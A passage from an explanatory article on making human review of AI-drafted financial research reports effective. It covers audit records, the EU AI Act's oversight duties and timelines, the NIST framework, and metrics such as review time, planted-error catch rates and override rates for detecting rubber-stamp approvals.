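For each report, the firm would record the version of the filing, the versions of the tools, the gates' results, the pages the reviewer opened, what they changed and who released the report. Software can record nearly all of this automatically.

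When the checks miss an error, the firm would first correct the report and then ask which check could have caught it and whether that check ran. For the 11.1% figure, no check compared the prior-year revenue with last year's report. The operations manager would add that comparison as a rule in warning mode, search earlier reports for the same filing layout and add the filing to the set of test cases. "The reviewer should have noticed" is an adequate finding only if the reviewer had the filing and enough time to read it.

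### What the law and standards require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

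The Act therefore sets requirements for both the reviewer's ability and their authority. It does not specify how long a review should take or what share of errors a reviewer should catch. Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is safety components in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, along with some of the products themselves. The second is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, education, credit scoring of individuals, essential public services and law enforcement. The Act exempts some of these listed systems if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The list does not cover the research firm's reports on publicly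 traded companies, so Article 14 does not apply to them. Article 14 probably would apply if the firm used AI to rank job applicants in the EU.

Under the original timetable, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A firm with a high-risk system should confirm the dates in the current text of the Act before planning around them.

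The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework applies to any AI system and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations distinguish the roles of people who use an AI system from those of people who oversee it, define and document how oversight works, and assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that does not behave as intended. As under the Act, each organisation decides how much checking is enough. A small firm can use the framework as a source of questions without complying with every line.

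### Telling scrutiny from signatures

A sceptic might object that reviewers will sign because the system requires a signature, leaving the firm with a complete record of checks that nobody really made. The objection has some force. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, approvals without comment grew much faster than written comments. A signature also protects the organisation, which can point to a person who approved the output. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

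But informal checking has the same weakness and leaves no record that would reveal it. A formal system can at least measure whether review is working. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest three measures: the average time spent on each case, the share of planted errors that reviewers detect, and how often reviewers override or escalate outputs.

Review times can expose the most cursory reviews. If the standard requires a 12-minute comparison with the filing and most logged approvals took 40 seconds, the reviewers skipped the comparison in those cases. A long review time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the window open while doing something else. The firm would learn more from a record of whether the reviewer opened the cited page.

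The override rate needs a second number beside it. Suppose a reviewer returns 2% of reports and approves the rest unchanged. As Kasneci and Kasneci note, a high approval rate may mean either that the AI is very good or that the review is ceremonial. Random audits of drafts before review can help to tell these apart. If the reviewer returns a share o of reports and a share q contain errors, the catch rate (c) cannot be higher than

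o / q.

A reviewer who returns 2% of drafts could be catching every faulty one if audits find errors in 2% of drafts, but is catching at most a fifth if audits find errors in 10%, and fewer if some of the returned drafts were correct. The firm should not set a target for how many drafts a reviewer returns, since a reviewer can easily meet it by returning drafts for trivial faults such as a misplaced comma.

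Planted errors measure the catch rate directly, and they are the hardest of these measures to satisfy without reading the report. A small firm needs a long time to get precise results from them, as the earlier example of 20 errors in eight weeks showed. Even so, a reviewer who misses nine of the first ten is almost certainly either not doing the check the standard describes or doing it without the evidence it needs.

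To test whether reviewers have real authority, which none of these measures does, the firm can check what happened to the reports they tried to hold. If managers released nearly all of them unchanged within minutes, either the reviewers were usually wrong or managers disregarded their objections. A second expert can examine a few of the reports to find out which. The firm could also run a drill in which a reviewer tries to stop a test report just before the fourth tool sends it. If the reviewer has to find a colleague with the right password first, they don't have the authority in practice that the policy gives them.

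When the measures show that a review is not working, the firm can give the reviewer the time, evidence or authority they lack. If it does not, it should stop asking for their signature, because approval without a proper check can mislead whoever handles the report next.
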